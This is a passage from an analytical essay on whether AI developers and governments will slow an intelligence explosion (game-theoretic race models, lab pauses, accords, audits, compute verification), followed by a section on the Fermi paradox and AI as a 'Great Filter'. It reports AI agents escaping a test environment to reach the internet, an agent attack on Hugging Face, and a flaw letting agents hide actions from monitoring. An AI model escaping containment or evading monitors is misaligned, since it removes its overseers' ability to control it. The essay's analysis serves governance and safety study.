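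| 3/2 | No | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Each does what it expects the other to do |

When the damage from each start adds up, starting gives a player 1 and costs it r, whatever the other player does. A selfish player therefore starts if r is below 1 and abstains if it is above 1. If both start, each gains 1 and loses 2r, so both end up worse off than if neither had started when r is above 1/2. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1. Below 1/2, both players benefit from the race. Vinge expected governments to press on even in deadly fear, but in this version of the game a selfish player who expects r to be above 1 would not start.

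The result changes if a second process adds no danger. This happens if runaway self-improvement either always ends humanity or never does, and nobody knows which. If your rival is going to start anyway, you already face the whole risk and may as well have the benefit. With r at 3/2, both players abstaining is an equilibrium, because neither gains by changing its choice alone, but both players starting is also an equilibrium. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, in which the players' task is to coordinate on the better outcome. Conitzer thinks this game is closer to the usual argument for starting, which is that the others will do it anyway.

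In this last game, you get −1/2 if you start, whatever your rival does. If you abstain, you get 0 if your rival also abstains and −3/2 if your rival starts, so abstaining is better if you think the chance of your rival starting is below one in three. The general cut-off is 1 − 1/r, where r is the ratio of expected damage to benefit. If the expected damage were ten times the benefit, abstaining would be better unless you were at least 90% sure that your rival would start. Restraint therefore takes less trust when the danger is greater, provided that both players see the danger.

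Rivals may not hold back. Suppose one developer puts r at 1/4 and another puts it at 3/2, and the damage is no greater if both start than if only one does. The first starts whatever the other does. The second knows this and starts too, although it expects the result to be terrible. One confident developer can therefore draw in a fearful one, so disagreement about the danger is at least as serious an obstacle to restraint as selfishness.

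Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between his two assumptions. If a second process added half as much damage as the first, the players would face a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 2/3 and 1, and a coordination problem when r is between 1 and 2. Above 2, neither would start. The model also leaves out a lot. For example, nobody starts recursive self-improvement by pressing a single button, though Conitzer notes that people could make the decision more clear-cut by agreeing on a clear red line.

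Conitzer illustrates the coordination problem with two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but neither would light one if they lived alone. If one tenant lights candles anyway, the other can't change whether the house burns down, and so might as well enjoy candles too. Conitzer finds this situation crazy. His best explanation is habit, since both tenants used to light tiny candles that did no harm, and one day the shops had only big ones. AI developers are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead. He thinks people should be able to coordinate on the safer course, because the big candles have changed the situation.

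In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a different decision. Every team joins the race and chooses how careful to be. Taking care slows a team down but makes its AI more likely to be safe if it wins. Disaster is more likely when there are more teams and when they are more hostile to one another, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, it is also more likely when teams know more about everyone's capabilities, including their own, because a team that sees a rival close behind will take less care in order to stay ahead.

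Conitzer's coordination game seems to lead to the opposite conclusion, since a player who knows that the other has abstained can safely abstain too. But the two models deal with different information. Learning how far a rival has got may speed up a race, while proof that the rival is keeping to an agreement may end it. A monitoring scheme could therefore do harm if it publishes everyone's progress but can't confirm that anyone is holding back.

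### Short pauses and a faster pace

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is good evidence for the fifth premise, since a company that had promised restraint made that restraint depend on its lead over rivals.

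The people who build these systems have become more willing to ask for limits. In July over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support international work on the tools for slowing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, points out that the letter gives no specific justification for its main claims, including that full automation of AI research is close. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

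Anthropic itself was speeding up at the time. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR researchers were studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff when the essay came out. They concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to three times as fast), and that AI systems doing research probably caused most of the increase. The figures come from a summary by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's own examination in September had found no sustained twofold acceleration, which is consistent with the lower part of METR's range.

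Amodei could be sincere, because in both a Prisoner's Dilemma and the coordination game, a player can want everyone to stop and still do best by going ahead if the others do. For the same reason, though, calls for joint restraint are weak evidence that anyone will hold back alone.

The pauses are better evidence, because they delayed the companies' own training. In August OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed training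 on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

No law forced either company to do this, and neither waited for its rivals. So the fifth premise is false if it means that no developer will ever stop for any reason. But the pauses followed incidents, lasted days or weeks, and ended when the company itself judged that it had fixed the problem. They also gave up little of the companies' lead. IFP estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind the leading American ones, and 11 days is less than 5% of that. A pause that used up half the lead would be a much harder test, and no company has tried one. Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November.

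OpenAI resumed training three weeks before announcing it on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that wanted to pause in return would not have known when OpenAI's pause had ended, and in a coordination game, restraint that others can't see does little to encourage them to hold back.

### What governments have agreed

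On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). They promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to act on the auditors' findings. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It also doesn't appear to cover the rest of the industry.

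CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it easier to tell whether the companies keep their word. But the promised controls are about containment and alignment, so a company could honour all of them while developing AI as fast as it liked.

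Liability might do more to change the incentives. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. In Conitzer's game with damage that adds up, a player who had to compensate the other for the harm it caused would gain 1 − 2r by starting instead of 1 − r. It would then start only if r was below 1/2, which is exactly when a race benefits both players, so the Prisoner's Dilemma would disappear. In practice, this could work for moderate harms but not for the worst ones, because no company could pay for them and nobody could sue after human extinction.

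The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that he expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

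Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails but doesn't explain what these are. Bessent was more specific, describing an understanding that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as wanting AI to "remain under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

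None of this limits how fast either country develops AI, and Trump has ruled out such limits. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, he said the United States opposed any global regulation and anything else that might control or restrain the technology, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports. The fifth premise is therefore better supported for states than for companies. It could still prove false for states, because an alert channel and shared testing methods would help governments that later decide to go further, and may bring the two sides' estimates of the danger closer.

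### Seeing inside the companies

Most detailed proposals aim to give governments the knowledge and powers to slow an intelligence explosion if one begins, without asking anyone to stop now. Chan and colleagues start with reporting, because developers use their best research systems internally first, and an explosion could be well under way before outsiders noticed. They want companies to report standard figures to governments and auditors, including the share of research that AI systems contribute and how companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues lacked the budget figures when they tried to calculate how close the loop was to sustaining itself.

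Current laws leave large gaps in what developers must disclose. California and New York require the biggest developers to publish their safety frameworks, but IFP notes that neither state's law would have made OpenAI disclose the July attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally. IFP supports this kind of mandatory reporting but would leave the disclosure of most scientific figures voluntary. It regards such voluntary disclosure as a return to earlier practice, since OpenAI published the architecture and training method of GPT-3 in 2020.

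Reports are only as good as the measurements in them. The capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A report is also useless if nobody can act on it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks, and adds that governments may need new legal powers to intervene in time. (The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors work at Chinese institutions, such as Tsinghua University, as well as Western ones.)

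An auditor inside the company can check its figures rather than trust them. Chan and colleagues compare such auditors to the inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. For example, METR saw results for unreleased models in its work at Anthropic, and these made it much harder to dispute that progress had sped up. Someone who looked only at published models could argue that the only speedup was one jump with the Mythos model.

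The same audit shows how little outsiders may be able to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, and the race model supports it. But readers must then trust METR's judgement, and METR is unsure how to interpret much of what it saw. A government could require companies to show the full evidence to officials and publish only the conclusions.

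OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the access that employees have. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. Auditors who can't confirm a repair or stop the work can provide information about it but can't control it. A company can also stop inviting auditors, which is why Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider making audits compulsory.

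### Slowing and stopping the work

Limits on the rate of capability growth would directly slow an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could make such a limit a condition of continued development. For example, a rule might allow a developer one doubling of training efficiency every four and a half months, which is roughly the recent pace. A developer whose automated researchers worked ten times as fast would use up its allowance in about two weeks and then have to work on something else for the next four months.

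The rule needs a measure that everyone accepts. METR could say only that progress at Anthropic was between 1.3 and three times its former rate. If the legal limit had been twice the former rate, nobody could have said whether Anthropic had broken it. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and has published its own figures. Perplexity is a single number that is fairly easy to calculate, but OpenAI's figures are for pretraining, the first stage of making a model. Developers can also make a model more capable in later stages, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and put its extra effort into those stages.

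IFP prefers to set thresholds for particular research activities. If a developer crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to safety research or to new applications of existing models. Progress under this scheme could still be much faster than today. Somebody would have to define the dangerous activities in advance, and IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to draft guidelines. The boundary would be hard to draw, because better methods for training safe models may also produce more capable ones.

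A government might also need to stop a single experiment at once, so Chan and colleagues want data centre operators to help prepare procedures for halting one. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers build tools to detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing power, for instance by training a model without permission, and plan how to restrict the agents or shut them down. They want this done by the time losing its AI agents would reduce a company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers.

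People can't stop an experiment unless they know it is happening. OpenAI took more than a week to discover what its agents were doing in July. Clymer and colleagues therefore say that the tools must work even against agents that try to defeat them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

Compulsory waiting periods might slow a system down even if nobody notices anything wrong. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tests this in a simulation where an agent looks for improvements by testing ideas one at a time. A more intelligent agent picks good ideas more often, but each test takes just as long. In the digital version, a "superintelligent" agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten steps also needed a slow authorisation, its advantage fell to 2.8 times. Its advantage shrinks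 because it wastes little time on bad ideas, so waiting for authorisation takes up a larger share of its time.

Luuk concludes that governments should limit what AI systems may do and know before they try to limit intelligence. However, the agents in Luuk's simulation always wait for permission, which real ones have not always done. Luuk also accepts that digital work is harder to slow down than physical work, because digital tests are so quick. In the simulation, even a perfect searcher needed about 95 times as long in the physical world as in the digital one. Most AI research is digital, so an explosion driven by software would begin where progress is hardest to slow down.

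### Checking a rival's computers

Governments can enforce limits on their own companies through the courts. A limit that binds two rival countries is much harder to enforce, because each needs to know whether the other is keeping to it. AI research depends on large numbers of chips in data centres, which are easier to observe than ideas. IFP describes several ways to check how a rival uses them:

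- Meters in a data centre could record its power use, from which inspectors could infer what kind of work the chips were doing.
- Secure mechanisms in the chips could confirm facts about a computation without revealing its contents.
- An automatic check could run a small sample of the declared work again and compare the results.
- An AI system that both sides trusted could examine confidential data, report only whether anyone had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory.

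Sampling is more likely to catch a forbidden training run that consists of many jobs. Suppose inspectors repeat a random 1% of all jobs. They have about a 95% chance of checking at least one job from a run of 300, but only about a 10% chance if the run has ten. Sampling can't catch a run in a secret data centre, so IFP wants intelligence agencies to look for undeclared computing power by using satellites and following the trade in chips.

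None of these methods is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them. IFP proposes a public-private consortium to develop the technology, with prize competitions in which teams sign mock agreements and win money for cheating undetected or for catching others. It also wants DARPA, the US military's research agency, to build prototypes. DARPA's predecessor did this in Project Vela, which developed ways to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. Without better tools, countries that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to accept large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. IFP warns that "pacing" AI development could then become a euphemism for pausing it.

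Verification helps most in the coordination game, where a government would start racing only out of fear that its rival will. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each government expects to gain from racing whatever its rival does, so verification works only if it comes with a penalty, such as losing chip supplies or the rival ending its own restraint.

### Plans made in advance

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare emergency plans and rehearse them in war games. IFP wants officials and companies to plan for the "day after" capabilities surge, including which researchers and computers to move to other work. It doesn't expect them to follow the plan exactly, and sees the main value in the planning itself. A plan still requires people with the authority to carry it out and a signal for when to begin.

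Anthropic's policy already contains such a signal, a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. After reading METR's report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands. Whatever that analysis concludes, commitments of this type have a weakness, because the company that would have to change course also decides whether the condition has been met.

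Preparation also takes time. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most of the safety practices they recommend need more than two years. One of them, protecting AI software against theft by the most capable attackers, would take years and go far beyond what leading companies were doing. Work that began when the paper appeared would be ready in 2027 at the earliest, and it is unclear whether that is soon enough. Statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic put full automation of AI research at 2028, while in a simple METR forecast, AI systems do over 99% of the tasks by 2032.

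### The case against slowing

Slowing down would delay AI's benefits even if everyone did it. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and some people would die waiting for them if it were delayed. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next hundred years, unless a catastrophe at the start destroyed them all. A one-year delay would then lose about 1% of the total, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. Someone who gives special weight to people alive today would require a larger reduction in risk, because those who die during that year would not benefit from a safer future.

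IFP answers that pacing need not delay most of the benefits. Present models have many undeveloped uses, and companies could redirect computing power from automated research to those uses. This argument works for benefits that existing or slightly better models can provide, but a cure that only a far more capable system could find would still come later.

The second objection is that restraint would give the lead to someone less careful. If only American companies slowed down, Chinese developers could catch up, and the world might face the same dangers while the people who had tried to avoid them had less say. The usual reply is that a lead is useful because it lets its holder slow down. With an eight-month lead, American companies could spend several months on safety and still be first. IFP wants to lengthen the lead through tighter chip controls and better protection against theft.

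These aims conflict. Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists chips and export controls among the main unresolved disputes. The United States would be asking China to accept limits while trying to keep it behind. Chinese leaders might reasonably suspect that the limits were also meant to keep China behind. An agreement that let both countries verify each other's conduct would ease that suspicion, but it would require the United States to open its own data centres to some form of checking.

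Giving anyone the power to slow AI research is itself risky. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to hold back every company except the one it favours. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Because of this risk, IFP requires that its proposals not create a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

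But power could become concentrated without any such rules. If one company automated its research and kept the resulting systems for internal use, its lead in capabilities over everyone else might grow every month. Leaving the process alone would then favour whoever was ahead when it began. IFP also doubts that governments would leave it alone for long. If serious harm occurred and nobody had prepared a targeted response, politicians under pressure might adopt a much cruder measure, such as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres, which would delay medical and commercial uses of AI along with the dangerous research.

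## Does the silence of the universe show that most civilisations fail?

The claim that most civilisations do not survive an intelligence explosion needs evidence about other civilisations. Astronomers have found none, but some writers treat that absence as evidence for the claim. Their argument goes back to 1950, when Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at Los Alamos why nobody had seen any sign of aliens in a galaxy with so many stars.

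Fermi's question is hard to dismiss because the galaxy is so old. According to *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), a technological civilisation would need between 1 million and 100 million years to spread through the galaxy, whose disc is about 10 billion years old. A civilisation could have started late, travelled slowly and still have reached every star by now.

### The Great Filter

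The economist Robin Hanson turned Fermi's question into an argument about our future. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. The first seven are a suitable star system, molecules that copy themselves, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, and tool-using animals with big brains. The eighth is our present stage and the ninth is expansion. As far as anyone can tell, nothing among the billion trillion stars of the visible universe has completed all nine, so at least one step must be much less likely than it looks.

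If the improbable step is an early one, such as the origin of cells, we are already past it. If it comes between our stage and expansion, nearly every civilisation that reaches our stage fails to expand. Hanson thinks that finding fossils on another planet would probably be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy and that the improbable step is more likely to be ahead of us.

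The argument works only if we can expect civilisations to expand into space, and Hanson expects this because it takes only a few willing individuals. Imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, but Europeans went exploring anyway. Similarly, most members of an advanced civilisation might prefer to stay at home, but some would leave if others couldn't stop them. He also expects settlers to change the places they settle, for example by surrounding a star with solar collectors, but the asteroids, Jupiter and the nearby stars all look natural.

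Hanson has some evidence that hard steps lie behind us. Suppose you have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and they would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You will almost always fail, but in the rare hours when you open all five, the last two locks each take about 0.24 hours on average, although one is ten times as hard as the other. This is because any attempt that took much longer would not have fitted into the hour.

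Hard steps in evolution should likewise look evenly spaced on any planet where they all happened in time. Earth's fossil record shows about five roughly equal periods between major changes, as it would if several steps were hard. This evidence is only suggestive, because two of the changes coincided with environmental shifts, such as the arrival of an oxygen-rich atmosphere.

### AI as the filter

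People connected the filter with AI almost at once. In September 1996 a contributor to a mailing list suggested that the filter might lie ahead of us, at the singularity. In *Re: The Great Filter*, Hanson (1996) replied that a filter ahead of us would leave humanity one chance in 10^20 of ever starting a wave of expansion.

The best-known recent version comes from Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), he proposes that civilisations usually develop superintelligence before they can live permanently on more than one planet. He thinks AI will arrive first because software can improve almost without physical constraints, while space travel needs energy, materials and ways to keep people alive. An AI disaster could then destroy the whole civilisation, because it would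 have no independent settlements elsewhere to survive and learn from what happened.

He concludes that technical civilisations typically last 100 to 200 years. He then estimates how many we should expect to find using the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which detectable civilisations arise by how long each lasts. With optimistic values for the origin of life and intelligence, one such civilisation arises in the galaxy every hundred years. If each lasts one or two centuries, only one or two exist at any time, and present radio telescopes would probably miss them.

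The lifetime is Garrett's assumption about how soon AI destroys its makers, not a measurement. The calculation shows that short-lived civilisations are compatible with the failure to detect signals, but so is a galaxy in which no other civilisation ever existed. In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) find that if intelligent life is common, technological civilisations can last at most about 5,000 years under their most optimistic scenario. They present this as an upper bound, not a prediction, and it disappears if intelligent life is rare.

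The same caution applies to a simulation of the Milky Way that Xiang Cai and colleagues published in 2021. IBTimes UK's *Chilling Alien Theory* reports that the probability of self-annihilation affected the results more than any other parameter. That probability is therefore important to know, but the simulation's sensitivity to it doesn't show how high it is.

### Where is the AI?

An AI that destroyed its makers would still exist. It could build spacecraft, and it would need no air or food on the journey. If it spread from its makers' planet, astronomers should be able to see that too, just as they should see a civilisation spreading. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) quotes Hanson's remark that the disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible".

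This objection to blaming AI for the silence leaves open how dangerous AI is. In the essay's example, a planet might have one chance in a googol (10^100) of producing intelligent life, which would then have one chance in ten of surviving an intelligence explosion. The sky would be silent because intelligent life is rare, and AI would still be extremely dangerous to anyone who built it. But the more civilisations you think have reached our stage, the harder it is to believe that AI usually destroys them and then expands.

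Two other papers strengthen the objection. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) argues that a sufficiently powerful AI will tend to expand and gather resources unless its designers carefully prevent it, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) adds that if a civilisation has already built probes that copy themselves, its later death doesn't explain the silence, because the probes carry on without it.

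Garrett accepts that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space. He describes two kinds of disaster. In one, AI-controlled weapons set off a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines, which would explain the silence. In the other, a superintelligence kills its makers with an engineered virus, but Garrett still has to explain what happens to the superintelligence afterwards.

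### Three replies

One possible answer is that the AI dies as well. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, thinks that falling birth rates are the filter and that machines are only tools, which will stop working once their makers are gone. He infers from the silence that machines never become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonising the universe. But a probe doesn't need to be conscious to follow instructions to copy itself. An AI might kill its makers while it still depended on them to run power stations and replace broken chips, but to explain the silence, nearly every such AI would have to make that mistake. An AI advanced enough to design its own successors could probably foresee the problem.

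Another answer is that the AI does not expand far into space. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) suggests that additional resources eventually bring so little benefit that nobody has a reason to settle whole galaxies. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov made a similar argument in 2026. He expects rational AI to lose interest in large-scale expansion if the motive is mainly prestige or romance.

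In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) replies to Popov that there are rational motives for expansion too, such as keeping copies of everything valuable in more than one place. Expansion would also take little energy. Sending a 10-kilogram probe to another star at 1% of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours. At one launch a year, a civilisation could send a probe to every star within 100 light years in about 10,000 years. A single AI with a reason to do this would be enough, so the argument for staying at home has to hold for practically every AI for as long as it exists.

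The remaining answer is that the AI has spread but we can't detect it. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) describes AI that is almost everywhere but so thinly spread that it leaves no detectable footprint. It would avoid visible signs because it regarded them as a waste of resources, not because it was hiding. Ivliev also expects expansion to be quiet, with small probes and little use of local materials. He still thinks an old civilisation of this kind would have left something in or near the Solar System, and concludes that probably none ever arose within reach of us. But people have not searched the Solar System nearly well enough to rule out an inactive object the size of a suitcase.

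The last two answers also weaken the case that civilisations fail. If powerful AI systems always stay at home or spread invisibly, those that remain under their makers' control might do the same. We would then see an empty sky even if every civilisation had survived. The silence remains evidence of failure only under the first answer, in which the AI perishes too.

### How many failures would explain the silence?

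Suppose the first answer is right, so that failed civilisations leave nothing behind, and survivors spread visibly and have had time to reach us. If N civilisations have gone through an intelligence explosion, each with an independent 1% chance of surviving, the chance that we see none is 0.99^N, or about e^(−N/100). This is 37% for N = 100 and less than one in 20,000 for N = 1,000.

| Civilisations that reach an intelligence explosion | Chance of silence if 1 in 100 survives | If 1 in 1,000 survives | If 1 in a million survives |
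|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.005% | 37% | 99.9% |
| 1 million | Practically zero | Practically zero | 37% |

A 99% failure rate therefore explains the silence only if few civilisations arise. If ten arise, silence would not be very surprising even if the failure rate were much lower. At a 90% failure rate, for example, the chance of silence would still be 35%.

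Garrett's optimistic assumptions require a far stricter filter. One new civilisation every hundred years adds up to 50 million over five billion years. If 1% survived, half a million would have spread through the galaxy. No more than about one in 50 million could survive for there to be even a 37% chance of silence, so AI destroying almost all of them would not be enough to explain it.

The silence is also much less likely if some of the AIs outlive their makers. Suppose that 1% of civilisations survive and half of the rest leave behind an AI that spreads visibly. With only ten civilisations, the chance of seeing nothing would be about one in 1,100.

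*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) quotes two conditions from Bostrom that a technology must meet to explain the silence. Virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations must discover it, and the discovery must almost always lead to disaster. The paper then shows how a modest danger can silence almost all civilisations if it never goes away. In one of its examples, biotechnology silences half of the remaining civilisations about every 700 years. After 56,000 years, or 80 halvings, only about one in 10^24 is left.

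If an intelligence explosion is a single event, a civilisation either survives it or doesn't, so the danger does not accumulate over time. To explain the silence, that one event would have to be fatal nearly every time. The calculation also assumes that each civilisation's fate is independent of the others'. If control were impossible in principle, every civilisation would fail for the same reason, and N would not matter. But the silence would still require every uncontrollable AI to perish, stay at home or go unnoticed.

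### An empty sky without any failures

Most of this reasoning starts from the belief that many civilisations must have existed. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this belief comes from treating rough guesses as exact.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses an invented example to show how averages can hide the chance of an empty galaxy. Suppose that the chance of a civilisation arising at a given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If you use the average of 0.1 for every factor, the chance is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, you would then expect 100 civilisations, and the probability of finding none would be about 4 in 10^44. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty in 21% of trials, because a few small factors are enough to make the product tiny.

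The real uncertainty is much greater, mainly because nobody knows how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues let the rate at which life arises on a suitable planet vary over many tens of orders of magnitude. They centre this range on one origin of life per planet, which is generous. Under these assumptions, the average number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million, but there is a 52% probability that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% probability that we are alone in the observable universe. The average is so high only because a minority of cases contain enormous numbers of civilisations.

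The failure to find anyone raises the probability that we are alone in the galaxy to between 53% and 99.6%. The lower figure accounts only for a search for signals from 1,000 stars, and the higher one assumes that nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy. Either way, the silence mostly changes what we should believe about the origin of life. The median estimate of the share of suitable planets where life appears falls by a factor of between seven and 10^37, while the median estimate of a civilisation's lifetime falls by at most half.

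A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose you think it equally likely that no other civilisations have arisen in the galaxy or that 100 have. Suppose you also think each civilisation's chance of surviving and spreading is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. Seeing nobody should raise your probability that the survival rate is 1% from 50% to only about 58%, because if no others arose, you would see nobody whatever the rate. It should raise your probability that no others arose from 50% to about 85%. If you had been certain that 100 others had arisen, seeing nobody would have practically ruled out the 50% survival rate.

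Sandberg and colleagues chose the range for the origin of life themselves, and other researchers might choose a narrower one. When they used only the spread of estimates in the published literature, the probability that we are alone in the galaxy was about 30%, which is still high enough to make an empty sky unsurprising. They say their conclusion about survival could change if scientists reduced the uncertainty about the early steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding a second, independent origin of life nearby might reduce it that much, which is why Hanson would consider such a discovery bad news.

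### Civilisations that are too fast to see

Alternatively, many civilisations may have succeeded, but we can't see them yet. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which expand quickly, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent others from arising there.

The argument for grabby civilisations begins with a puzzle about why humans appeared so early. If evolution has to complete six hard steps, the chance of completing them all grows with the sixth power of the time available, so a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long has a million times the chance. Many small stars will far outlast the Sun. Most advanced life should therefore appear long after today, unless there are few hard steps and long-lived planets are unsuitable for it. Grabby civilisations would explain why we are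 early, because once they have filled the universe, there are no empty regions left where new civilisations can appear.

The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues use the history of life on Earth to estimate the number of hard steps, and the date at which we appeared to estimate how often grabby civilisations arise. The third parameter is how fast these civilisations expand, which must be very high, or we would see their regions as huge patches in the sky. If they expand at close to the speed of light, they arrive shortly after their light does. They therefore already control most of the places from which anyone could see them, and observers like us exist only in places they haven't reached. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave no one to observe them.

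On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and we might meet one between 200 million and 2 billion years from now. Many civilisations could then have succeeded elsewhere even though our sky is quiet.

The model also limits how many civilisations have failed near us. Suppose grabby civilisations develop from quiet ones that last a million years on average. To expect that even one other quiet civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, you have to assume that fewer than about one in 10,000 becomes grabby. To expect that one is active now, you have to assume that fewer than about one in 10 million does. Hanson and colleagues call such low chances depressing, since we may be a quiet civilisation ourselves. But if one in a hundred became grabby, we would expect only about 0.01 other quiet civilisations in the whole history of our galaxy. The galaxy would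 be silent because almost no civilisations had existed there to fail, and it would also be silent if half of all quiet civilisations succeeded.

A grabby civilisation is also not necessarily a success for its makers. An AI that killed its makers and then expanded would fit the definition too, so we can't use the model to estimate how often people keep control.

The case for grabby civilisations depends heavily on the claim that we are early. If planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life, our early appearance is less surprising and there is less need for grabby civilisations to explain it. Hanson and colleagues answer that theories that rule out these planets assume advanced life can arise only in conditions much like Earth's, and would fail if it could also arise on ocean worlds.

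### Does our own existence point to a later filter?

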